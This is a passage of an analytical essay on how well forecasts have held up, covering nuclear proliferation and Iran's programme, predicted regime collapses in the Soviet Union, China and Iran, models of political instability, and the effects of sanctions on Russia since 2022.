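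If the two camps had made those bets beforehand, and their predictions followed bell curves, a result of 0.40 would have been about 800 times as likely under the meliorist's prediction. Allowing for sampling error, and treating all 126 comparisons as independent, reduces that ratio to about 30. The real ratio must be lower, because the comparisons cover the same countries at several horizons. The nuclear forecasts are decent evidence against the claim that all skill disappears after five years. They give no reason to trust experts' forecasts about borders, or about subjects nobody has tested.

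A single event could also reverse the ranking. The nuclear experts saw less risk of nuclear war than other forecasters did, and they scored better because no war happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the non-experts (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such disasters, for which lower is also better. When an event happens, this score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave it. Someone who said 10% scores 2.3, half the 4.6 of someone who said 1%. Their Brier scores would be much closer together, at 0.81 and 0.98.

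### Warnings that provoke action

A forecast is harder to score when it changes the outcome. At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful". There were four at the time. By 1975, only China and India had also tested a device, though Israel probably had undeclared weapons. Today there are only nine.

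Kennedy's warning was badly wrong as a plain prediction, but it was conditional on governments failing to act, and they did act. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb.

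Forecasters can allow for such reactions. Suppose governments respond to a published probability p so that the real chance of a new nuclear power becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. With no published forecast, the chance is 60%. Publishing 60% lowers the chance to 30%, which makes the forecast look alarmist, while publishing 40% lowers it to exactly 40%. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that published election forecasts can allow for voters' reactions in a similar way, as long as those reactions vary smoothly with the forecast. However, a forecaster who wants to prevent proliferation has a reason to publish 60% anyway, because that lowers the real chance further.

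Forecasters whose warnings don't come true can always claim that the warnings prompted action that prevented the outcome. That claim is credible only if separate evidence shows that somebody changed course because of the action. South Korea and Taiwan provide such evidence for Kennedy's warning. But he was counting countries that might acquire a bomb, and many of those that could have built one had little wish to. His warning was probably too pessimistic even for a world in which Washington did nothing, though we can't tell by how much.

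The same process may help explain why Tetlock's forecasters overestimated proliferation. Powerful governments work hard to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, but make no comparable joint effort to stop borders from changing.

### Thirty years of warnings about Iran

Warnings about Iran's nuclear program have included dates since the early 1990s. In 1992 Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament, said Iran could build a bomb within three to five years. That year Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, expected Iran to have nuclear warheads by 1999. In 1995 American and Israeli officials told the *New York Times* that Iran might be about five years away from a bomb. In September 2012 Netanyahu, by then prime minister, told the United Nations that by the following summer Iran could be within months or even weeks of having enough enriched uranium for its first bomb.

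If the chance of a bomb stayed at about 13% a year, one would always be about five years away, but the chance of no bomb between 1992 and 2026 would be only about 1%. Either the warnings greatly overstated the risk or something later reduced it.

There is good evidence that outside action did reduce it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*, reports that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped the programme mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. Sabotage later destroyed some of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2015, Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.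 After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned those limits, which suggests that they had been holding it back.

Many of the warnings also confused being able to build a bomb with deciding to build one. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium, or 7 atoms in every 1,000, is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60%. Ignoring losses, enriching 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to 60% means removing all but about 12 of them, and reaching 90% means removing only about 4 more.

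Iran had reached that point by the time Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. The warnings about capability were therefore decades too early, and Iran still hadn't built the weapon that some of them predicted.

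In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues informally asked other scholars which countries might plausibly have had a different nuclear history since 1997. Iran was the only country for which the scholars thought this moderately plausible. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had gone nuclear slightly increases the experts' advantage, so their concern about Iran lowered their actual score but was defensible.

### Iran's programme in late 2026

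The 12-day campaign in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and President Donald Trump named preventing an Iranian bomb as one of its main aims. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that attacks hit nuclear facilities again. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal, and Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported that Iran had pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's government has survived, but there is no permanent settlement.

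Nobody outside Iran knows how much of its nuclear programme is left. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites since June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

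The agency has also noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran probably keeps uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there. The traffic may mean that Iran is moving some of it, but the traffic alone isn't proof.

Talks have also stalled. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the June agreement, to focus on domestic matters. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*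 reports that Iran has raised the possibility of enriching to 90%.

The bombing could make the old warnings either self-defeating or self-fulfilling. Trump argues that in the long term force is "the only answer", and the strikes did wreck the plants that would have let Iran take the last step to a bomb quickly. But Iran still has nuclear material, and the attacks gave it a stronger motive to build a weapon and a reason to keep inspectors out. Supporters and opponents of the strikes will each have an explanation whether or not Iran builds a bomb. If it tests one in the next few years, for example, supporters will say that it was always going to, and opponents will say that the strikes caused it.

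## Forecasts that governments would fall: the Soviet Union, China and Iran

Tetlock's experts did fairly well at forecasting nuclear weapons, which take years of detectable work to build. The fall of a government is harder to forecast because it can happen within weeks, and many of the people who would bring it down keep their views to themselves. The Soviet Union ended sooner than nearly all specialists expected, while China's Communist Party and Iran's Islamic Republic have outlasted well-known predictions of their collapse.

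### Amalrik and the Soviet specialists

In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay abroad, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, in which he argued that it would not. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) describes his reasons. He thought the system had become too rigid to renew itself, educated professionals wanted the rule of law, and workers and farmers were discontented. He expected people to react with violent anger if living standards stopped rising. Any serious shock would then topple the regime, which he believed could not suppress the nationalism of its many peoples.

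Amalrik also described how the Soviet government would fall, in a scenario summarised by Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future*. China would start a war between 1975 and 1980, and the United States would not help Moscow. The Soviet army would have to leave Eastern Europe, which would break away. Riots would follow at home, and a final defeat or disturbance would bring down the government. *New Notes from Underground*, Reeve's review of the essay, gives 1985 as the latest date for the collapse.

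The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, seven years after the date in Amalrik's title. Under the 30% rule that Mullins applied to technology forecasts, a 14-year forecast can miss by about four years and still count as correct, so this one fails. China never attacked, and the Soviet Union ended through failed reforms, a botched coup and decisions by the leaders of the republics. But Amalrik was right that Eastern Europe would leave Soviet control first and that nationalism would break up the country. He also thought that some republics might form a loose association like the British Commonwealth, as they did in 1991.

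Amalrik's forecast looked foolish in 1984. A Northern Virginia Community College page on Amalrik quotes the dissident Natan Sharansky, whose KGB jailers reminded him that year that Amalrik was dead "and the USSR is still standing!" Amalrik's later reputation is partly a result of selection, since people had been predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917 and we remember the one whose date was close.

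Most specialists made the opposite error. Lipset and Bence report that in 1987 virtually all Western experts thought Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would stay within the communist system. Archie Brown, a British scholar who was hopeful about the reforms, thought it unrealistic to demand a full market economy. William Odom, a sceptical US Army analyst, argued that Gorbachev could not want fundamental change because he would have almost no chance of controlling it. Odom was right about the lack of control but wrong to infer that Gorbachev would stop short. In May 1988 American intelligence still saw a remote to low chance of a serious challenge to communist rule in Eastern Europe within five years, but the governments there fell the following year.

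The Soviet Union's weaknesses were publicly known. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used official Soviet statistics to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, which was happening in no other industrialised country. In a 1980 forecast that he had trouble getting published, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that the country was overextended and would very probably go into extensive decline before the twenty-first century. He expected central power in Russia to break down and Russia to lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. His forecast was arguably better than Amalrik's, because it allowed for twenty years and didn't depend on a war.

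Lipset and Bence blame the specialists' theories for much of the failure. Specialists who saw the Soviet Union as totalitarian found it hard to imagine how such a system could change from within, while those who thought interest groups bargained there, somewhat as in the West, did not see why it needed to change fundamentally. The sociologist Daniel Bell had argued more generally that analysts can chart slow social changes, such as a fall in economic growth, but that rulers' decisions are harder to predict because they depend on accident and folly. Specialists could still have been expected to recognize that collapse was possible, but most ruled it out.

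The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* disputes that American intelligence failed to predict the Soviet collapse. Its case is strongest for the final months. In April 1991, four months before hardliners attempted a coup, a CIA paper warned that they were preparing to use force. But a warning given once the crisis was under way is little evidence of whether anyone in 1980 could have foreseen the collapse.

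The collapse therefore came later than one forecast and earlier than most others. A researcher who collected predictions only from people who expected a collapse would find that it came late, whereas one who surveyed all the specialists in 1985 would find that it came early.

### Gordon Chang and China

In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the American lawyer and commentator Gordon Chang predicted that the People's Republic would fall within "five years, perhaps ten". He argued that state banks had made huge loans to state companies that could not repay them, and that China's imminent entry into the World Trade Organization would expose those companies to foreign competition. The bad loans were real, and many economists worried about them.

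Over the next decade, the Chinese economy grew by about 10% a year. The government moved many of the bad loans off the banks' books and put new capital into the largest banks. Membership of the trade organisation helped exports to boom. Chang was right about a weakness but underestimated the government's means of dealing with it.

In 2006 Chang published an article called "Halfway to China's Collapse". In December 2011, shortly before the deadline, he conceded in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that his prediction had been wrong, moved the date to 2012 and told readers to "bet on it". He said he had been wrong mainly because Beijing had evaded many of its trade obligations. He also gave new reasons for expecting trouble, including the end of the global boom and an ageing population. China's growth later slowed and its workforce began to shrink, but the Communist Party is still in power in late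 2026.

Chang's revised forecast is harder to defend than his original one. A forecaster who expects a country to collapse within ten years and sees it survive should usually lower their estimate of the risk. Chang instead raised his, first predicting a collapse within a decade and then one within a year.

### Iran's government after the war of 2026

The US-Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on its first day. Many people thought the government might fall too. Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026) reports that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave it a 59% chance of surviving the operation, and a 55% chance of collapsing by the end of 2027. (Arab News describes these figures as shares of gamblers, but they are prices, which roughly correspond to probabilities.)

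By 8 June the market implied a 1% chance that the government would collapse by the end of that month, and a 13% chance that it would by the end of 2027. If we score the original 41% chance of collapse as a forecast about June, its Brier score is 0.41², or 0.17, while a forecast that the government was certain to survive scores zero. One question isn't enough to show that the market was badly calibrated, because an event with a 41% chance fails to happen 59% of the time.

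Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week after the strike. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported in July that nobody knew where he was and that he had not even sent a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Power had passed to a group of military, clerical and civilian figures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026).

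Iran's system of government has lasted. *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi and Myre, 2026) found in August that it had taken a harder line instead of collapsing. At the end of November, *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (Journal21, 2026) described it as militarily weakened but not overthrown. Even its exiled opponents treat Mojtaba Khamenei as the country's leader. *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei’s Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026), published on an opposition group's website on 2 December, described the clergy as still trying to establish his standing as a religious scholar.

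Whether this counts as survival depends a little on the definition. President Trump said in June that the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders and that the third was "very rational". A forecast of new leaders would have been right. But the Islamic Republic's institutions still govern, and most people who forecast its fall meant that those institutions would lose power.

Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) gives two reasons for the Iranian government's survival: its opponents were divided, and it stepped up repression. Some observers also think that foreign attack led the government's critics to support it. This is hard to check, because people have good reason to say they support a government that punishes dissent, whatever they think.

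### Hidden thresholds

Iran had surprised forecasters in the opposite direction in 1979. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) collects the evidence, including a CIA study of September 1977 that found the Shah's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. The Soviet Union and China backed him almost to the end. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, predicted victory in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Lenin had made a similar mistake early in 1917. Weeks before the revolution in Russia, he said in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see it.

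These people had excellent information and a great deal to lose, so better spying would probably not have helped much. Kuran's explanation is that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer, and people switch at different points, starting with those who hate the government most.

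In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out what can happen when such switching points differ. He defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His example uses a crowd of 100, but ten people are enough to illustrate the idea.

| Society | Thresholds of its ten members | People who end up protesting |
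|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In society A, the person with threshold 0 protests alone. This brings out the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring out the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are in the street. In society B, the second person needs to see two protesters but sees only one, so the protest stops. The average threshold is 4.5 in society A and 4.6 in B. An observer would see two quiet societies with almost the same level of discontent, and since people hide their thresholds, even a careful opinion poll might not tell them apart.

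In a country of millions, one person's threshold will rarely matter this much, but a small change in the distribution of thresholds still can. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the protest stops at about four people, but with a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone joins. People are no angrier on average in the second case, but their thresholds are slightly more spread out, so a few more people are willing to join early and get the protest started.

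The theory also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once it is safe to complain, people reveal grievances they had hidden for years. *Now out of never* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It), a summary of Kuran's article applying the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, adds that people who join late portray themselves as long-standing opponents. Historians then find abundant evidence of discontent that no forecaster could have collected beforehand.

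Kuran (1995) argues in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions will inevitably continue to surprise forecasters. The theory does not identify which countries will have them, and it is hard to test because nobody can measure the thresholds in advance. Kuran also chose cases that were surprising, and he acknowledges that some regime changes, such as those that follow long civil wars, develop more gradually.

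Mass protests do not always bring down a government, either. Soviet troops crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, but in 1989 most of Eastern Europe's communist governments gave way without a serious fight. Walder and Lu (2017), in *Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime*, contrast accounts that explain collapse by the scale of protest with theories that focus on the state itself. They studied the collapse of local governments in China in early 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, and found that officials often turned on their own superiors. Officials and soldiers have thresholds for turning against a government too, and usually even better reasons to hide them. In Iran in 2026, too few of them had reached their thresholds for the government to fall, even after the supreme leader's death.

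### Why "soon" is usually wrong

Suppose a government has a constant 5% chance of falling each year. The median wait is then 13.5 years. A forecaster who says the government will fall soon will usually be wrong, even with a perfect understanding of the country's weaknesses. The forecast has a 23% chance of being right if "soon" means within five years, and a 40% chance if it means within ten.

If a government has a 5% chance of falling each year, a forecaster who predicts every five years that it will fall within the next five will be wrong more than three times on average before being right. A second forecaster could agree about the risk but predict each time that the government will survive. That forecast will be right 77% of the time, but people will remember the one time it was wrong. Soviet specialists built up good records for decades by predicting survival, and many of those records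 would have been just as good if the specialists had known nothing about the country's problems.

This defends people who warn about a risk, but not Chang's timetable. If Chang was 90% sure that the party would collapse within ten years, the implied yearly risk was about 21%, and at that rate the party would have had a 0.3% chance of lasting until 2026. At a yearly risk of 5%, it would have had a 28% chance. The party's survival is therefore strong evidence against Chang's confidence but only weak evidence against a modest risk. Someone who thought in 2001 that yearly risks of 5% and 1% were equally plausible should now give the 5% figure about a one-in-four chance.

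The yearly risk can also change quickly. If both of Polymarket's February figures for Iran are taken as probabilities, and the first one ran to the end of June, bettors expected a risk of about 12% a month for four months, then about 1.5% a month until the end of 2027. They thought the government would probably fall soon if it fell at all. Its survival through June was therefore a good reason to lower the forecast sharply, as the market did, whereas four quiet months would have changed the forecast very little if the expected risk had been constant.

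### Countries at risk

The best systematic evidence comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) looked for conditions that preceded civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as the overthrow of a democracy or the break-up of the Soviet Union. It compared 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with stable countries in the same region and year, using data from two years before each outbreak.

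They tested a long list of variables and kept four:

- the type of regime, in five categories
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated against a minority

Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions as in full autocracies, other things being equal. Full democracies were about as stable as full autocracies. Once the model included the four variables, adding income, inequality, ethnic diversity or oil exports did not usefully improve it. The model correctly classified about 80% of both the unstable and the stable cases.

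Goldstone and colleagues then simulated how an analyst would have used the model from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model using only earlier data and ranked the world's countries by risk two years ahead. The table counts each country separately for each year.

| Predicted risk | Instability began | Stayed stable | Share with instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
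| Other four-fifths | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

The model picked out 18 of the 21 outbreaks of instability but also raised 233 false alarms. Instability was over 20 times as common in the countries with high predicted risk as in the rest. That comparison is more informative than overall accuracy, because the model was right 81% of the time, while a forecast of stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time and missed every outbreak.

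The false alarm count also makes the model look worse than it is. If a country ranks near the top for six years and civil war begins in the sixth, the table counts five false alarms and one success, although the warning was reasonable throughout. Defenders of such models therefore say the models show which countries are at risk, but not when trouble will come.

The figures support this defence. Fourteen of the 21 outbreaks occurred in countries in the top tenth of the ranking, a rate of roughly 11% a year for those countries. At a constant 11%, about 44% of them would have an outbreak within five years and 69% within ten. Goldstone and colleagues estimated from data covering a longer period that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth had one within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The risk for a highly ranked country is therefore roughly constant, with a median wait of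 about six years. The model was also still about 75% accurate when they used data from four years before an outbreak instead of two, as one would expect if it detects lasting conditions rather than a particular approaching crisis.

Knowing which governments are at risk is useful to an aid agency or an insurer, which can spread its commitments across many countries, but much less useful to someone who has to decide about one country this year.

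The test was not completely blind, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, which covered most of the outbreaks the model was then used to predict. *The Future is a Moving Target* (2024) reassessed the model on later years. According to PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, accuracy fell significantly, and the Arab uprisings that began in 2010 were only part of the reason. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict also became less accurate. The reassessment concludes that the causes of instability change over time. Some of the decline may also come from having fitted the model too closely to the earlier period. Lists of countries at risk can therefore go out of date, so they also need regular testing.

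The model also counts civil wars that the government wins as events to predict, not just the fall of governments. It leaves out peaceful transitions to democracy, so Romania is the only country whose 1989 revolution is on the list. The model placed Iran in the top tenth before 2004, when the Task Force recorded an adverse regime change there, but the Islamic Republic did not fall that year.

The model would have been a useful check on Chang's forecast for China, because Goldstone and colleagues give China as an example of a full autocracy, one of the two most stable types of government. But GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, warns that the model tends to underpredict instability in low-income full autocracies. It recommends combining the model with the judgement of country experts, though in the Soviet case most of those experts were wrong.

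## Sanctions on Russia since 2022: expected and actual effects

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other countries froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They also cut several large banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, and restricted exports of advanced technology. Within weeks, economists predicted a deep recession in Russia. Their forecasts are precise and easy to score, though they looked only one to three years ahead and so are not long-run forecasts.

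### The forecasts of spring 2022

In April 2022 the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2022) forecast that Russian output would fall by 8.5%. The World Bank's *Emerging economies in Europe and Central Asia also hit hard* (2022) forecast a fall of 11.2%, and the Bank of Russia (2022), the country's central bank, expected a fall of 8–10%.

| Growth in output | IMF | World Bank | Bank of Russia | Actual, as later revised |
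|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −8.5% | −11.2% | −10% to −8% | −1.4% |
| 2023 | −2.3% | 0.6% | −3% to 0% | 4.1% |
| 2024 | – | 1.3% | 2.5% to 3.5% | 4.9% |

Russia's output in 2024 was nearly 8% above its 2021 level, whereas the World Bank's forecast implied that it would be almost 10% below. Russia's central bank made much the same forecast and had no reason to exaggerate the damage, so Western wishful thinking can't explain the error.

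The actual figures come from Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency, which has revised them considerably. Interfax's *Russian GDP grows 4.1% in 2024, as in 2023* (2025) gave a first estimate of 4.1% growth for 2024, and Kasyanchuk's *GDP data* reports that Rosstat has since raised it to 4.9%. Some economists suspect that Rosstat understates inflation, which would make growth look too high. But for the World Bank's forecast to have been right, prices would have to have risen about 19% more by 2024 than Rosstat reported.

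The small fall in output in 2022 also has to be compared with the growth expected before the war. In January 2022, the month before the invasion, the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would grow by 2.8% that year. Growth was 4.2 percentage points lower than that, a little over a third of the 11.3-point shortfall implied by the IMF's April forecast. The gap had closed by 2024, when output was almost exactly what it would have been if the economy had grown by 2.8% in 2022 and then by 2.1% a year, the rate the IMF had forecast for 2023.

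Growth has since slowed sharply, to 1% in 2025 and 1% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kommersant's *В третьем квартале ВВП России вырос на 1%* (2026). Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026) lists full-year 2026 forecasts of 0.9% from the IMF, 0.8% from the World Bank and 0.6% from Russia's economy ministry. If growth is about 1% this year, output would be roughly 2% below the extended pre-war path.

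### Predicting damage and predicting peace

The IMF said the sanctions were meant to press Russia to end the war, but its forecast covered only the economy. On 24 March 2022 President Joe Biden said that keeping up the sanctions for the rest of the year was "what will stop" Vladimir Putin. Others hoped the sanctions would bring down Putin's government.

A forecast like Biden's comes true only if the sanctions do serious damage and that damage changes Russian policy. If the chance of serious damage were 80%, and the chance that such damage would change policy were 15%, the forecast would have a 12% chance of coming true, even though most economists would have called the damage very likely.

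The war was still going on in late 2026, so Biden was wrong. But his error is weaker evidence about the second condition than it seems, because Russia never had the recession that was supposed to put pressure on Putin. Nobody knows what a fall of 11% would have done.

### Why the early damage was small

The sanctions largely spared energy at first. The IMF warned that the fall in Russian output could double if energy came under sanctions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IMF cuts Russia's growth outlook to -8.5% in 2022* (2022). Europe went on buying Russian oil and gas, and its ban on most seaborne crude took effect only in December 2022, after Russian companies had spent nine months able to look for other customers. The G7 countries also designed their price cap of $60 a barrel to keep Russian oil flowing, because they feared a price shock.

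High energy prices also helped Russia, which earned more from its energy exports while it could buy much less abroad. Nabiullina (2022), in *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina*, expected a record current account surplus of up to $145 billion, but the actual surplus was well over $200 billion.

Capital controls stopped the financial panic. The rouble lost close to 60% of its value, but the central bank raised its interest rate to 20%, and Russia restricted the movement of money abroad. By April the rouble was back near its pre-invasion level. Nabiullina, the bank's governor, said that with capital movements restricted, the exchange rate depended mainly on trade, and the trade surplus was large because imports had collapsed. Many people instead took the rouble's recovery as a sign that the sanctions had failed.

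By April 2022, forecasters already knew most of the reasons Russia avoided a financial collapse, so those reasons explain little of the error in their forecasts. The IMF knew about the capital controls and the rouble's recovery, and it assumed that further sanctions would exempt energy. It also assumed that oil would average about $107 a barrel in 2022. Oil averaged about $96, although European gas prices reached records that summer.

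The rerouting of trade is a better explanation. India and China bought the oil that Europe gave up, and companies in Turkey, Central Asia and elsewhere resold Western goods to Russia. Nabiullina had expected Russia to reroute part of its trade over two years, but the central bank seems to have underestimated how much difference this would make. Rerouting was expensive, however. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, estimates that Russian crude sold for about $20 a barrel less than comparable oil over the past year. It expects an average export price of $72 in 2026, so the discount costs Russia more than a fifth of the undiscounted price.

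War spending probably mattered most. According to BOFIT, government spending has risen by an average of 15% a year since 2022, mainly because of the war. GDP includes a tank at the price the government pays for it, even if it is destroyed a week later. Suppose a country makes 100 units of output, 5 of them for the army. If military output rises to 12 and civilian output falls from 95 to 92, GDP grows by 4% although civilians have less. Kasyanchuk reports that Russia's output of "other vehicles and equipment", a category that includes military production, rose by 32% in 2025.

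Private consumption grew along with military production, by 6.0% in 2023 and 5.4% in 2024 according to World Bank data, as arms factories and the army bid up wages. Many households benefited from the boom, whatever its long-term effect on the country.

The governments imposing the sanctions were also slow to enforce them. The United States began threatening foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry only in December 2023, and it sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, only in October 2025. The Bank of Finland's *BOFIT Forecast for Russia 2026–2028* (2026) reports that new oil sanctions hit Russian exports hard in 2025. The United States later issued licences that eased the restrictions on Rosneft and Lukoil during the war with Iran, according to CEPA's *Russia settles for stagnation*.

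### A target that adapts

Unlike most of the technologies in earlier cases, sanctions have opponents trying to defeat them, and forecasters can go wrong by overlooking this. In a hypothetical example, a country sells 100 barrels of oil a month to customers who all stop buying. Every quarter it finds new buyers for a third of the barrels it still can't sell, at a 20% discount. After a year it sells 80 barrels a month, and its revenue is 36% below the starting level. Once it has found buyers for everything, the loss is 20%. A forecaster who assumed it would find no new buyers would have predicted a 100% loss, correctly expecting lasting harm but greatly overestimating it in the first few years.

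The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument in 1976. He warned that a government cannot rely on a model fitted to people's past behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy, because people will change their behaviour in response. American energy models of the 1970s had a similar fault, since they left out improvements in efficiency.

This error is clearest in the Russian forecasts' treatment of the budget. The Bank of Russia based its April forecast on spending decisions that the government had already made, so it left out most of the extra spending that followed. This is normal practice because a central bank can't easily publish guesses about what its own government will do next. The prediction of a 10% recession also gave the government a good reason to spend more, so the forecast may have contributed to its own error.

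Russian adaptation doesn't always defeat sanctions, because Western governments adapt too. They target tankers, banks and middlemen, and each new measure can do damage until Russian companies find a way around it. Forecasting the total effect therefore requires guessing which side will adapt faster, and economic models are not designed to predict that.

### Effects that build up slowly

Some of the damage that forecasters expected in 2022 seems to have arrived in 2025 and 2026, most strikingly in investment. The Bank of Russia had forecast that investment would fall by 16–20% in 2022. Instead, according to a BOFIT review, fixed investment grew by about 9% a year from 2022 to 2024 and then shrank by 0.4% in 2025. Preliminary figures for the first half of 2026 show a drop of 10% from a year earlier.

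BOFIT attributes the fall to the end of large projects, lower profits and expensive loans. The central bank's interest rate was still 14% in September 2026, largely because government spending kept pushing up prices. Sanctions make it harder to raise money and buy equipment abroad, but much of the fall is due to the war itself and might have happened without any sanctions, so it can't simply be counted as the predicted collapse arriving three years late.

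Workers are scarce in Russia, and real wages were still rising by about 4% a year in the second quarter of 2026. Army recruitment, emigration and an ageing population explain the shortage better than sanctions do.

Russia's financial reserves have shrunk. In August 2026, its National Wealth Fund held liquid assets worth about 1.7% of GDP, compared with roughly 6–7% before the invasion. The government expects a deficit of about 3% of GDP this year, and the fund's liquid assets could cover a deficit of that size for about seven months. But government debt is only about 15% of GDP, Russian banks can still lend to the state, and BOFIT sees no sign of an immediate collapse.

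There is less evidence about technology. BOFIT reports that sanctions still restrict Russia's access to it, but a company that uses an older machine tool or a Chinese substitute may lose only a little productivity each year. A loss of half a percentage point of growth a year would be hard to detect in 2026, but after a decade it would leave the economy about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

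Comparing industries isolates the effect of sanctions better than looking at the whole economy, because high interest rates and labour shortages affect almost every industry. According to BOFIT (2025), the loss of European markets hit timber, coal, gas and tyres especially hard. The output of sawmills, base metals, iron ore and rubber products fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2024, while the economy as a whole grew by almost 8%. This is good evidence of lasting damage, though these industries are a small part of the economy.

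Ukraine's attacks on refineries and oil terminals are a further complication. Russia exported about 10% less oil by volume in August 2026 than a year earlier, and BOFIT attributes much of the drop to these attacks and the export restrictions that followed.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known record of sanctions. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases, or about 35%, counted as successes.

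In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 claimed successes and accepted only five. He judged that force had decided 18 of them, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes and three were impossible to determine. That left a success rate of about 4% across all the cases studied.

Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had answered a different question. Pape tested whether sanctions can replace force, while the original study tested whether they help, often alongside other pressure. Both questions are reasonable, and the choice between them explains much of the gap between 4% and 35%. A forecast that sanctions alone will end a war should start near Pape's 4%.

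The 2007 edition covered more cases and again found an overall success rate of 34%. Sanctions with modest aims, such as the release of a prisoner, succeeded about half the time, but those meant to disrupt military adventures succeeded in only 4 of 19 cases (21%). This is the closest base rate for Russia, and it is probably too high, because few of those targets were as large as Russia or had nuclear weapons.

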